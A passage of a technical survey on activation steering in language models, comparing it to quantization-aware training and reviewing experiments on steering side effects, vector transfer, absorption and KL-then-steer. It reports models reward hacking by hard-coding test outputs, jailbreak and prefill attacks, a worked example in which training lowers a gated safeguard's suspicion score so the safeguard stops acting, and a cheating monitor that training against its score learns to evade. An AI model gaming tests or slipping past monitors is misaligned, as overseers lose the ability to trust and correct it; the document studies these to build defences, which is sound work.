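Training with rounding from the start works less well than adding it late. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model on a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens and varied the share they spent on quantization-aware training. Accuracy was highest when the first 90% of training ran at full precision and the last 10% ran with rounding. Rounding throughout training and rounding only afterward both did worse.

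*Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) tested models with 86 million to 2.2 billion parameters and found that the best share of training to do with rounding grows with the total amount of computation, so 10% isn't always best. In 268 training runs with 4-bit weights and activations, *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the error from rounding falls as models get larger but rises as they train on more tokens.

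The size of the disturbance affects how the network adapts to it during training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, quantization-aware training at 3 or 4 bits changed the weights by 10–20% in total and needed about 10 billion tokens. At 2 bits or fewer, it changed them by about 40% and needed about 30 billion. Liu and colleagues describe the change at 3 or 4 bits as compensation, in which weights move to nearby grid points, and the change at 2 bits or fewer as reconstruction, in which the network has to form new representations.

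Reinforcement learning can fail if the disturbance is too large. Lv and colleagues applied it directly to a 1.5-billion-parameter model damaged by round-to-nearest quantization to 3 bits. The model's average score on three mathematics tests rose only from 10.4% to 10.8%, because it produced too few correct answers to reward. When they first trained the quantized model to match the original, its score rose to 55.5%, and reinforcement learning then added 1.3 points.

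*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* found that the settings used in full-precision training can also significantly change how much 3- or 4-bit rounding degrades a model. If the same is true of steering, two models trained without a steering vector could respond very differently when it is added later.

### Which hooks need a substitute gradient

Most steering hooks are simpler to train through than rounding. In the table below, g is the gradient with respect to the hook's output, v has length one, and u is a direction that a gated hook uses to decide whether to act:

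| Hook | Output | Gradient that reaches h | Substitute needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + cv | g | No |
| Ablation | h − v(v·h) | g − v(v·g) | No |
| Clamping to a fixed value k | h − v(v·h) + kv | g − v(v·g) | No |
| Hard gate | h + cv if u·h > τ, otherwise h | g, with nothing through the decision | Only to train the decision |
| Smooth gate, σ(u·h − τ) | h + σcv | g + c(v·g)σ′u | No |
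| Rounding the activation | q(h) | 0 almost everywhere | Yes |

The gradient passes through addition unchanged, as it does in the straight-through estimator, but for addition this is exact rather than an approximation. The gradient through ablation is also exact, including its zero component along v, described earlier.

Using the straight-through estimator for ablation would be a mistake. Suppose the data fit best at a shift of t = 2 and the hook sets the shift to 0. The true gradient is zero, but an identity gradient would be 0 − 2 = −2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the learned shift would grow by 0.2 at every step. After 100 steps it would be 20, with the loss unchanged. Removing the hook would then apply a shift of 20, ten times the best fit. The shift would keep growing because ablation holds the output fixed, whereas with rounding the master weight eventually crosses a threshold, which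 changes the output and reverses the gradient.

Quantization has a similar case at the ends of the grid, where moving a weight farther out doesn't change its rounded value. The usual straight-through estimator, which Nagel and colleagues also use, sets the gradient to zero there. A programmer could accidentally introduce the error into ablation by computing v(v·h) with gradient tracking off and then subtracting it from h as a constant. The forward pass would be correct, but the backward pass would treat ablation as the identity.

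Gated hooks are less straightforward. A developer might add a caution vector only when u·h, a measure of how suspicious a request looks, exceeds a threshold τ. The gradient can change what the model does on either side of the threshold, but it carries no information about the effect of crossing it. Bengio and colleagues tested the straight-through estimator on gates of this kind in a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The network had 2,000 gates, each of which switched on one unit about 10% of the time. Test error was 1.39% with straight-through gradients and 1.60% for the best baseline, so the estimator can train gates successfully.

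But a developer who uses a gate as a safeguard may not want training to control it. Suppose the gate opens when its reading is above 1, the reading is 1.1, and the open hook adds −2 to a shift that the data fit best at 0. The loss is ½(−2)² = 2. A straight-through gradient for the reading is (−2)(−2) = 4, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the reading to 0.7, which closes the gate and reduces the loss to zero. The model has learned to look less suspicious, and the safeguard no longer acts. Training can do the same with a smooth gate, using an exact gradient. With a hard gate and no substitute gradient, the reading could still drift below the threshold as a side effect of other updates, but no gradient through the gate would push it there.

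### Where the analogy fails

Quantization differs from steering mainly in the target of training. A quantized model should ideally behave exactly like the original, so Yvinec and Culliton trained Gemma 3 to match the unrounded model's probabilities. Lv and colleagues compared this target with training on written solutions, using Qwen3-4B at 3 bits. Matching the original model left an average drop of 9.3 points across three mathematics tests, while training on written solutions left a drop of 21.4. Training a steered model to match the original would remove the steering vector's effect.

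A fixed steering vector should also be easier to cancel than rounding error. Rounding affects each weight differently, and any correction to a weight is also rounded, so other weights have to compensate. Additive steering adds a constant offset, which a single opposite shift can cancel. Jacob and colleagues stored bias terms at 32 bits to avoid introducing such offsets by accident, because an error in a bias shifts many activations in the same way and damages accuracy. Additive steering introduces the offset deliberately, and training can use an exact gradient to remove it.

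Quantization also provides little evidence about behaviour after the hook is removed, since the rounding stays in place when the model is in use. Jacob and colleagues designed the rounding in training to match the phone's arithmetic and so avoid training–serving skew. In the one-weight example, the master weight ends up near 0.5, so switching the rounding off would give about 0.5 instead of the ideal 0.6. Wenshøj and colleagues describe a related problem in real networks. Quantization-aware training gives good accuracy at the precision it simulates, but it is hard to match that accuracy using existing methods for training weights that also work at other precisions. By the same reasoning, a model trained at one steering strength may work poorly at another.

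Rounding error in quantization most closely resembles the side effects of steering. A vector for caution might also make a model worse at arithmetic, and a developer would want training to cancel that damage, just as it cancels rounding error. But all of the change from rounding is unwanted, so the original model is the right target for every prompt. Steering also has an intended effect, which the developer has to separate from the damage. This is why Stickland and colleagues trained almost entirely on ordinary questions.

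## Experiments that steer a finished model

Post-hoc steering is the baseline that methods such as KL-then-steer have to beat. It can work badly because the vector points in a poor direction, because steering changes behaviours the developer wanted to keep, or because the model has changed since the developer computed the vector. Steering during training mainly helps with side effects, since training can repair damage that the loss measures. A poor vector needs a better method of finding vectors, and an outdated one may only need recomputing.

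Steering added after training stops working as soon as the developer removes the hook. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether the effect can outlast the vector within a single forward pass. It added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping everything the layers in between had computed from it. The effect would have survived the subtraction if those layers had already converted the vector into something else that drove the behaviour. In all 14 cases (seven vectors in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model), the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of it remained only when the vector was subtracted from blocks 22–24 onward in Qwen and blocks 18–25 onward in Llama. A model trained with the hook on would therefore have many layers in which to cancel the steering.

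### Extracted and optimized vectors

A developer can extract a vector from recorded activations, for example by taking a difference of means, or optimize it by gradient descent so that adding it produces the wanted answers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared the two approaches in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, using nine behaviours and 18 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained the optimized vectors, one per layer and added at every token, on 400 instructions while keeping the model's weights frozen.

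For extraction, they used the difference of means, the main direction of variation among the same differences, and the change in activations caused by putting examples in the prompt. They applied each vector at one layer or at every layer, which gave six variants, and chose the strength from five values using 200 separate instructions. All methods then faced 800 new instructions. For each run, the authors reported whichever extracted variant did best on those 800, a choice that favors extraction. These are the average scores:

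| Behaviour | Optimized vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Answering in French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Talking like a pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Talking like a grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Copying the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Returning the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Echoing the input under a condition | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Applying a letter cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |
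| Looking words up in a fixed table | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The first four scores measure how much the answer overlaps with a reference answer, with the unsteered model at 0. The other five are the share of exactly correct answers. The 0.43 for French is therefore a measure of overlap, not the share of answers in French. In separate runs on 11 of the models, optimized vectors produced French at least 92% of the time. An overlap score near zero means that steering brought the answers no closer to the reference. Extraction matched optimization only for bullet points. Across all nine behaviours, extraction averaged 0.17 and optimization averaged 0.68.

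Extraction might have failed because none of the five strengths tried was right, but a second comparison makes this unlikely. AxBench is a benchmark of 500 concepts that a model should work into its answers. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that lacks the concept scores 0 even if it is relevant and fluent. The comparison, on Gemma-2-2B, included strengths above and below the best one. The best extracted vector scored 0.21, and doubling its strength lowered this to 0.02 because the text became incoherent. The optimized vectors scored 0.87 and a LoRA scored 0.91.

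The extracted vectors mostly failed because they changed the model's answers too little. Their best version scored above zero on 132 of the 500 concepts, compared with 435 for the optimized vectors. But answers steered with that version were more relevant to the instruction (1.73 against 1.49), probably because steering often left them almost unchanged.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods of changing behaviour on two Gemma models and also found that learned interventions tend to do better than extracted ones. The failure of a difference-of-means vector is therefore only weak evidence that steering could not have produced the behaviour. An experiment that compares steering after training with steering during training should use a good vector in both. Otherwise, an improvement may seem to come from steering during training when a better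 vector would have produced it afterward.

### Training the vector but not the weights

Optimizing a vector does put steering inside a training loop, but only the vector changes, so the weights can't learn to compensate.

In the toy model, weights trained with a fixed hook end at θ = t − c, where c is the shift that the hook adds and t is the one that fits the data best. When θ is fixed at 0 and the hook is trainable, each step changes c instead:

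c ← c − η(c − t)

This ends at c = t, so the hook supplies the whole shift and removing it removes the whole effect. If both were trainable, they would receive the same gradient. Starting from 0 with equal step sizes, each would end at t/2, and removing the hook would leave half the shift in the weights.

A vector can also learn to suit the exact operation that the developer will use. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this for reward hacking, in which a model gets a reward without doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. They optimized one vector for ordinary addition and another for capping, which acts only when an activation extends too far along v:

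h′ = h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and a cap of τ = 1.5, the activation (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with v, so capping subtracts 0.5v and leaves (1.7, 0.6), whose dot product with v is 1.5. Capping doesn't change an activation whose dot product is below τ, so that activation contributes nothing to the gradient for v.

The training data came from 108 passages in which the model had committed to cheating. Minimizing the loss made each passage less likely and six honest alternatives more likely. An example stopped contributing once its loss was low enough, to avoid making the model incoherent. Without steering, the model cheated on 27% of the corrupted problems and solved 75% of the original ones. With the vector optimized to be added to its activations, it cheated on none of the corrupted problems and solved 82% of the original ones.

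Extraction also worked well here. Capping cut cheating to 3% or less and was effective with both a difference-of-means vector and an optimized one. The model already cheated without steering, so the activations for the contrast came from its own transcripts. Many chat models also use bullet points without prompting, which may be why extraction did well on that behaviour and badly on pirate talk. Meek and colleagues tested one model and mainly one kind of task. Putting a written set of principles in the prompt brought cheating to 2%, nearly as good a result as the best vector's.

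Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the weights frozen. The model's average on six math tests rose from 14.3% to 42.9%, almost as high as the 43.8% from training all the weights. Part of this gain comes from choosing tokens less randomly. The original model scored 14.3% when its answers were sampled from its probabilities, but 24.8% when it always took the most probable token.

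Freezing the weights limits what steering can do, because a constant vector can only bring out what the model already computes. Gröger and colleagues trained vectors to classify lists of made-up words by simple rules with three possible answers. The vectors learned rules based on first letter and number of words, but not one based on number of vowels, where they scored 36% and 37% on two models and guessing gives 33%. A linear readout couldn't recover the vowel answer from the frozen models' activations. A rank-64 LoRA reached 52% and 55% on the same rule. A developer who needs new knowledge or computation has to train some weights, which makes compensation possible.

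### How accurate a vector has to be

Gröger and colleagues also measured the effect of giving an optimized vector the wrong length or direction. Across the nine behaviours, the vector kept at least half of its effect between 0.61 and 1.86 times the trained strength. The effect therefore rises with strength and then falls. At twice the trained strength, bullet points kept 58% of their peak score and French kept 35%, while the two personas scored below the unsteered model.

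Direction mattered less, at least when the error was random. On the four style and language traits, half of the effect remained after the vector was turned 44° towards a random direction. The effect depended mostly on the vector's component along the trained direction, which is its strength multiplied by the cosine of the angle. At 60° this component is halved, so doubling the strength should restore it. Doubling the strength did raise the angle at which half of the effect was lost, from 44° to 70°.

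Errors towards another behaviour did much more damage. Rotating a vector only 26° towards the vector for a different trait halved its effect. A difference of means tends to produce this kind of error because it also captures unintended differences between the examples. Raising the vector's strength amplifies those differences too.

### Side effects of a good vector

Even a vector that reliably produces its target behaviour can change other behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects across 67 behaviours, such as concision, initiative and disclosing uncertainty, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They kept only the vectors that changed their own target behaviour, which left 47 to 52 per model. They then varied each vector's strength within a range that kept the text coherent, and a judge model rated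 every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median side effect changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. Random vectors changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects depend on the vector's direction and don't come from disturbing the model in general.

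Many of the side effects followed one pattern, which explained about 64% of the variance. Steering that made answers more elaborate also tended to make the model take more initiative and explain more, while steering the other way made it terser. A developer might avoid some side effects by removing this pattern from a vector. But when the authors removed it from the measurements, about half of the significant side effects hardly changed.

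Comparing steering vectors doesn't predict their side effects well. The usual check is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The best version of this check explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that two vectors have a single similarity score, but steering with each one often affects the other's behavior differently. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

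Ong and colleagues obtained better forecasts by estimating how a vector changes as it passes through the network. They used unsteered text to learn a map from activations at the steered layer to activations four or five layers later. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to activations, for each behaviour. They then passed the vector through the map and applied the probes to the result, which predicts whether each behaviour will increase or decrease without steering the model. The predicted direction was right for only 68–78% of the large side effects that the method flagged, but the predictions are still useful for deciding what to test first.

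A steering vector's effect on refusals needs to be tested directly. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found that vectors meant only to make three older chat models more helpful or better at formatting could weaken their refusals of harmful requests. Ong and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not usefully predict its effect on refusals.

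Yang and colleagues found that increasing a method's strength generally increased both the intended behaviour and the side effects, which they measured in language quality, reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal. Every steering method that produced more of the intended behaviour than a prompt written by a language model also caused more side effects. One of the strongest methods, which learns both a vector and how much of it to apply at each token, raised the rating for the intended concept by 1.30 points out of 2 on Gemma-2-9B, but its normalized side-effect scores worsened by 0.12 on average. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the intended effect often survived, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

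Training with steering on could reduce this damage, as training with rounding on reduces the damage from rounding error, but only if the training data distinguish the damage from the intended effect.

### Using an old vector in a further-trained model

If a developer computes a steering vector and then fine-tunes the model without applying it, nothing in the training pushes the weights to cancel the vector. The vector's effect can still change, because fine-tuning may move the relevant direction or alter how later layers use it.

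Sinii and colleagues tested the vectors they had trained for mathematics in other models of the same family. They measured the gain as a share of what the receiving model gained from vectors trained on it directly, so 1 means that the borrowed vectors worked equally well and 0 that they did nothing. For vectors trained on a base model, before any instruction tuning, the results were:

| Model family | Used in the instruct model | Used in the math model |
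|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | Not tested |

The vectors always helped, but lost between 6% and 68% of their effect. For transfers in other directions, such as from an instruct model back to its base, the values ranged from −0.34 to 0.74. The negative value means that the instruct model did worse with vectors trained on the 7-billion-parameter math model than with no vectors.

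Part of the effect that transfers may be just a change in how the answer begins. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained at the last layer alone mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. The transfer tests used vectors at every layer, so they don't show how much of the transferred effect came from changes like this.

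A vector can also have an effect in the later model that it did not have in the earlier one. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model stops in the middle of a solution, often with a word like "Wait", and tries another approach. They took 300 reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for reasoning, ran them through both models, and computed a vector in each from activations shortly before backtracking began.

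The backtracking vectors from the base model and the reasoning model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (an angle of 42°). The base model's vector triggered backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector triggered it in the base model. So fine-tuning left the direction largely in place and changed how the rest of the network responds to it. Comparing directions before and after training wouldn't reveal this change. The result comes from a single pair of models, and the direction explains only part of the behaviour, since the reasoning model sometimes backtracked without it.

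*Thinking Leakage* (2026) studied models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Further training in the mode without reasoning raised accuracy from 17% to 30%, averaged over 15 checkpoints, but also lengthened the answers from about 6,200 tokens to 10,400. The study had estimated a direction in the base model for reasoning that leaks into these answers. Subtracting the shift along that direction lowered accuracy to 23%. Subtracting the entire average change in activations lowered accuracy only slightly more, and the original direction accounted for 84% and 95% of that larger effect in the two comparisons. The correction also raised the share of answers that got stuck in loops from 15% to 22%.

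Tests of probes gave less favorable results. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that call for a refusal. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models and tested the probes again, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and random seed. Duan measured the probes by their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Rounding the weights lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a LoRA on top of rounded weights did so in 54%.

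The damage varied by subject, from 8% of cases for refusal to 57% for personal information. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still there but had moved away from the direction the old probe read. In a follow-up test, realigning the activations without new labels repaired all 111 damaged cases. A probe only reads activations, so a steering vector could keep working after a probe fails, or fail while a probe still works. Still, the result is a good reason to retest a vector after any fine-tuning, and it suggests that a correction that needs no new labels may be enough to repair it.

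### A monitor prepared before reinforcement learning

In the studies by Sinii and Ward and their colleagues, the later model already existed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared their intervention without using the later model. They started from GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never cheated on a set of programming tasks, although the program that checked the solutions had loopholes. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning with a LoRA, the model often exploited them.

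The researchers built a monitor without using examples of the model cheating. They had a different language model write texts in which a programmer exploits a loophole, considers one but decides against it, or solves the problem honestly. They ran these texts through the original GPT-OSS-20B, recorded its activations, and trained a small network on them to score each token for cheating from 0 to 1. They then kept the monitor fixed and tested it on 553 responses from the updated model, where it separated cheating tokens from others with an AUC of 0.995.

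The same monitor can also steer the model. At each token, the hook checks the score and, if it is above 0.5, moves the activation in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Unlike a fixed vector, this push depends on the activation, and the hook does nothing while the model works without cheating. The test used 64 programming problems, with one response to each. Without steering, the updated model cheated on 24 problems (37.5%) and solved 12 without cheating. With steering, no cheating was detected, and the model solved the same 12 problems and two more. However, more responses ended without an answer, so steering replaced some of the cheating with no solution.

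Finding no cheating in 64 problems doesn't rule out a true rate of up to about 5%, and the two extra solutions could easily be due to chance. Still, the result shows that an intervention built on an earlier model can work well after reinforcement learning has changed the behaviour it targets, even though the hook was off throughout that training.

This experiment can't show how long the effect would last, because it tested steering on only one model, at one point after 360 steps of low-rank training. Sinii and colleagues' instruct and math models had much more training, but they too allow only a before-and-after comparison. To measure how an old vector decays, researchers would need to test it at many checkpoints of a long run and compare it with a vector newly computed at each one. That comparison would show whether the old vector had gone out of date or the model had become harder to steer.

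Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained models with the monitor's score as a penalty in the loss, so that training could lower the score directly by changing the weights. After 720 steps, they ran known examples of cheating through these models, and the monitor's original alarm no longer went off. Ordinary reinforcement learning had left the monitor working because nothing in that training rewarded avoiding it.

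## Experiments that train a model to tolerate or absorb steering

A developer who plans to leave a steering vector on can train the model to tolerate it, so that the model keeps its other abilities while steered. A developer who wants to remove the hook can train the model to absorb the vector, so that the weights reproduce its effect. Both kinds of training can use two copies of one model: a frozen copy that supplies target answers and a second copy that learns to match them. The difference is which copy the hook steers:

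| | Frozen copy | Copy in training | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tolerance** | Unsteered | Steered | Steered |
| **Absorption** | Steered | Unsteered | Unsteered |

### KL-then-steer

KL-then-steer is the closest counterpart to quantization-aware training, because it trains a disturbed model to match the undisturbed original. Stickland and colleagues tested it in 2024 on a single model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which is now old and small. They first collected sentences about concepts such as crime and anger, and others about neutral concepts such as tennis and science. Each training step then works as follows:

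1. Decide at random whether to steer this batch. One batch in eight stays unsteered.
2. For a steered batch, pick a concept and compute a difference of means from 5 to 10 pairs of sentences, each pairing the concept with a neutral one.
3. Multiply this vector by a random strength between −c and c.
4. Run ordinary chat prompts through the model in training, with the vector added, and through the original model without it.
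5. Update a LoRA to bring the first model's next-token probabilities closer to the second's.

The loss in step 5 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for steered probabilities P and original probabilities Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

summed over every possible next token w. If the original model gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, and steering makes them equally likely, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Training on 200,000 chat examples took about 12 hours on one graphics card.

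In use, the authors steered the trained model with a harmlessness vector that they had computed from separate data. They tested it against ten jailbreak formats and against a stronger prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer into the model's own turn and lets the model continue. Negative strengths push towards caution here, and MT-Bench scores run up to 10:

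| Model | Strength | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Successful prefill attacks (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| Trained | 0 | 20.4 | 90 | 6.63 |
| Trained | −0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| Trained | −0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |

At a steering strength of −0.75, the vector protected both models equally well, but the trained model scored half a point higher on MT-Bench. Steering lowered the original model's score by 1.86 points and the trained model's by 1.46, so training removed only about a fifth of the damage. At −0.5, the drops were 0.48 and 0.20 points, so training removed more than half. Large rounding errors in quantization were likewise harder to compensate for than small ones.

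The safety results are less certain than they look in the table. The prefill test used only 50 requests, so each request counts for 2 percentage points, and steering never lowered the jailbreak rate by more than 3 points in either model. With an effect that small, it would be hard to notice if training had weakened the vector somewhat.

### The reported 44% reduction

In their abstract, Stickland and colleagues report that their best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks compared with the original model. This figure does not appear in their detailed results. KL-then-steer alone lowered the attack success rate from 20.3% to 17.6%, a relative reduction of 13%.

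The method the authors say reached 44% also includes safety training. They trained a separate LoRA with DPO to prefer harmless answers, then added it to the KL-then-steer model. With steering, this combination lowered the success rate to 13.5%, a reduction of a third. A version with a rank-one LoRA reached 10.6%, a reduction of 48%, but scored lower on MT-Bench (6.10 instead of 6.30).

Most of the reduction in jailbreak success comes from the safety training. The DPO model alone had a jailbreak success rate of 14.3% and an MT-Bench score of 6.43. Steering it lowered these to 13.4% and 6.17. Steering a model trained with both DPO and KL-then-steer gave 13.5% and 6.30, so KL-then-steer mainly preserved about 0.13 points of MT-Bench at nearly the same jailbreak rate.

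Steering only when a classifier flags a request as unsafe could also limit the damage. With Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, as the classifier, the original model kept its full MT-Bench score of 6.53 because Llama Guard 2 classified every MT-Bench question as safe. But at a steering strength of −0.5, its jailbreak rate was 20.0%, compared with 17.7% for the KL-then-steer model steered on every request.

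### Why the vector still works

The random signs prevent a constant shift from cancelling the vector, but later layers could still learn to detect the vector and subtract it, which would lower the KL loss further.

Stickland and colleagues explain the surviving effect by noting that the model learned its correction on ordinary chat prompts, which look quite different from jailbreak prompts. Suppose later layers subtract a share m of the steering vector, and m depends on how ordinary the prompt looks. If m is 0.9 for chat and 0.2 for a jailbreak, the vector keeps a tenth of its effect on chat and four fifths on the jailbreak. Training would not correct this difference, because it includes almost no unusual prompts.

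This explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly. One test would be to add jailbreak prompts to the training and check whether the harmlessness vector stops working. The vector might also have kept working because it came from different data than the training vectors, so the correction didn't fully apply to it.

A second task gives stronger evidence that the vector keeps its effect, but it doesn't show which of these two explanations is right. The authors steered the same trained model with an anti-sycophancy vector, where sycophancy means choosing an answer because the user suggested it. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, adding a randomly chosen suggestion to each. At a strength of −1, the original model's rate of choosing the suggested answer fell from 71% to 41%, and the trained model's fell from 68% to 35%. The share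 of correct answers rose from 28% to 37% in the original model and from 28% to 41% in the trained model.

Training therefore didn't weaken this vector's effect, although both the vector and the type of question were new. But the benefit for other abilities was small. At −1, steering lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 0.08 points and the trained model's by 0.02. At −1.5, it lowered both by about 0.4.

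It is still unknown whether KL-then-steer would work as well on current models. Something like it is still needed, since Ong and colleagues found widespread side effects in newer models.

### Training on corrections with the hook off

A developer might hope to teach tolerance more easily by training on written examples of recovery, without steering the model. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tried this after noticing that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes recovers from steering without any training for it. In one case, they asked it how to calculate a probability while steering it towards human body positions. It began by discussing standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability while still being steered. It recovered this way in 3.8% of its responses, compared with fewer than 1% of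 those from four smaller models.

They then fine-tuned one of the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that start off topic, admit the error and correct it. The loss covered only the correction, so the model wouldn't learn to go off topic. With more of these examples in the training data, the steered model tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed.

A separate test on the 70B model suggests why. With steering off, the researchers gave it the off-topic opening of a steered answer. When it tried to correct itself, it succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. The model can therefore usually return to the question once it notices the error, but under steering the vector keeps interfering with the new attempt. Training with steering off includes no such interference, so the loss doesn't reward overcoming it. McKenzie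 and colleagues tried only one training recipe and name fine-tuning under active steering as a next step.

Their results also point to a risk for KL-then-steer. A model that becomes good at recovering from unwanted steering may resist useful steering too, because nothing in the vector marks it as useful or unwanted.

### Absorbing a vector from a steered teacher's text

A model can absorb a vector through the student–teacher training described earlier, in which an unsteered student learns from a steered teacher's text. Blank and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher, steered it at one layer on every token of the prompt, and had it write 100,000 number sequences unrelated to the vector's meaning.

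To check whether the student had learned the vector, they computed the cosine between the teacher's vector and the average change in the student's activations from fine-tuning. With a rank-8 LoRA, the cosine passed 0.5 within 1,000 steps for every vector they tried, including random ones. When they trained all the weights, it passed 0.3. Two random directions in a space this large have a cosine near zero, so both results are far above chance. But a cosine of 0.5 means only a quarter of the change's squared length lies along the vector, so the student also changed in other ways.

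The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning is confounded because the full fine-tuning runs used a tenth of the learning rate and 3 epochs instead of 10. However, related experiments showed a similar difference. When a system prompt about loving an animal replaced the vector, students in three model families acquired the preference with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning.

Learning the direction didn't always change a student's behaviour. Students of teachers steered towards happiness, pirate talk, Shakespearean English, nature or conciseness showed the trait on ordinary questions. Vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang changed the teacher's answers less than 20% of the time, and the students of those teachers learned the direction without acquiring the trait. Absorption therefore can't make up for a vector that steers poorly. A developer can test the vector on the original model first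 and expect roughly the same result in the student.

The student also had to be the same model as the teacher. In the system-prompt version, a teacher told to love cats raised the share of students' answers naming cats as their favorite animal from 2% to 68%. For students of other sizes in the same family, the share rose by less than one percentage point. This limit probably matters less when the teacher writes ordinary text, since a different model can learn pirate talk from examples of it. Number sequences can carry the trait only through subtle patterns specific to one model.

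### Absorbing a vector from the student's own text

Training on a teacher's text works less well for long answers, because once the student makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, its answer contains text unlike anything in the training data. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the student on answers it writes itself. At each token, a frozen, steered copy of the model computes probabilities for the next token from what the student has written so far. The student, which has no steering hook, learns to match them.

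They used the method to improve reasoning. They sampled four attempts at each of 512 mathematics problems and separated those that reached the correct answer within 8,192 tokens from the rest. The steering direction was the difference between the two groups' mean activations. In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the teacher's hook moved each activation along this direction by 30% of the activation's length.

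To check that the vector helped before any training, the authors had the model continue partial attempts from the second group. The model reached the correct answer in 26.6% of cases without steering and 66.0% with it.

After 200 training steps, the unsteered student averaged 71.9% on four mathematics competitions, up from 67.6% for the original model. Four other models improved by 2 to 5 points. With random, shuffled or reversed vectors, the student's accuracy fell as training continued, so the gain depends on the vector's direction and doesn't come from extra training alone.

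Part of the student's gain may come from finishing sooner, because the vector separates short successful attempts from all other attempts. When Lu and colleagues computed a vector from correct and incorrect attempts of matching length, accuracy rose at first and then fell below the original model's. Their main comparison also leaves out the original model with steering on, so it doesn't show how much of the vector's benefit moved into the weights.

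Small differences between methods may be noise. The student scored 70.4% with a vector from 256 problems and 70.8% with one from only 16, although more data should have given a better vector. The method's lead over GRPO, which reached 70.8%, is therefore less convincing than its improvement over the original model.

### Folding a vector into the weights

Some steering can enter the weights without any training. Folding an ablation into the weights is exact, and a similar edit can amplify a direction:

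W′ = W + a·vvᵀW

where a is the strength of the amplification. This multiplies what the layer already writes along v by 1 + a. If a layer writes 2 units along v and a is 0.5, it will write 3. If it writes nothing along v, amplification adds nothing, so it can't create a behaviour that the model doesn't already represent. Distillation doesn't have this limit, because it can train the student on the outputs of additive steering.

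Once steering is in the weights, later training can change it. Glass and colleagues trained their brevity-edited models for about 420 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the answers. Afterward, the edited models' answers averaged 59 tokens, compared with 96 for unedited models that received the same training, so the edits still made answers shorter. The effect of supervised fine-tuning was less predictable, as described earlier, and Qwen3-14B kept only 29% of its brevity.

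### Design choices for intervention-aware training

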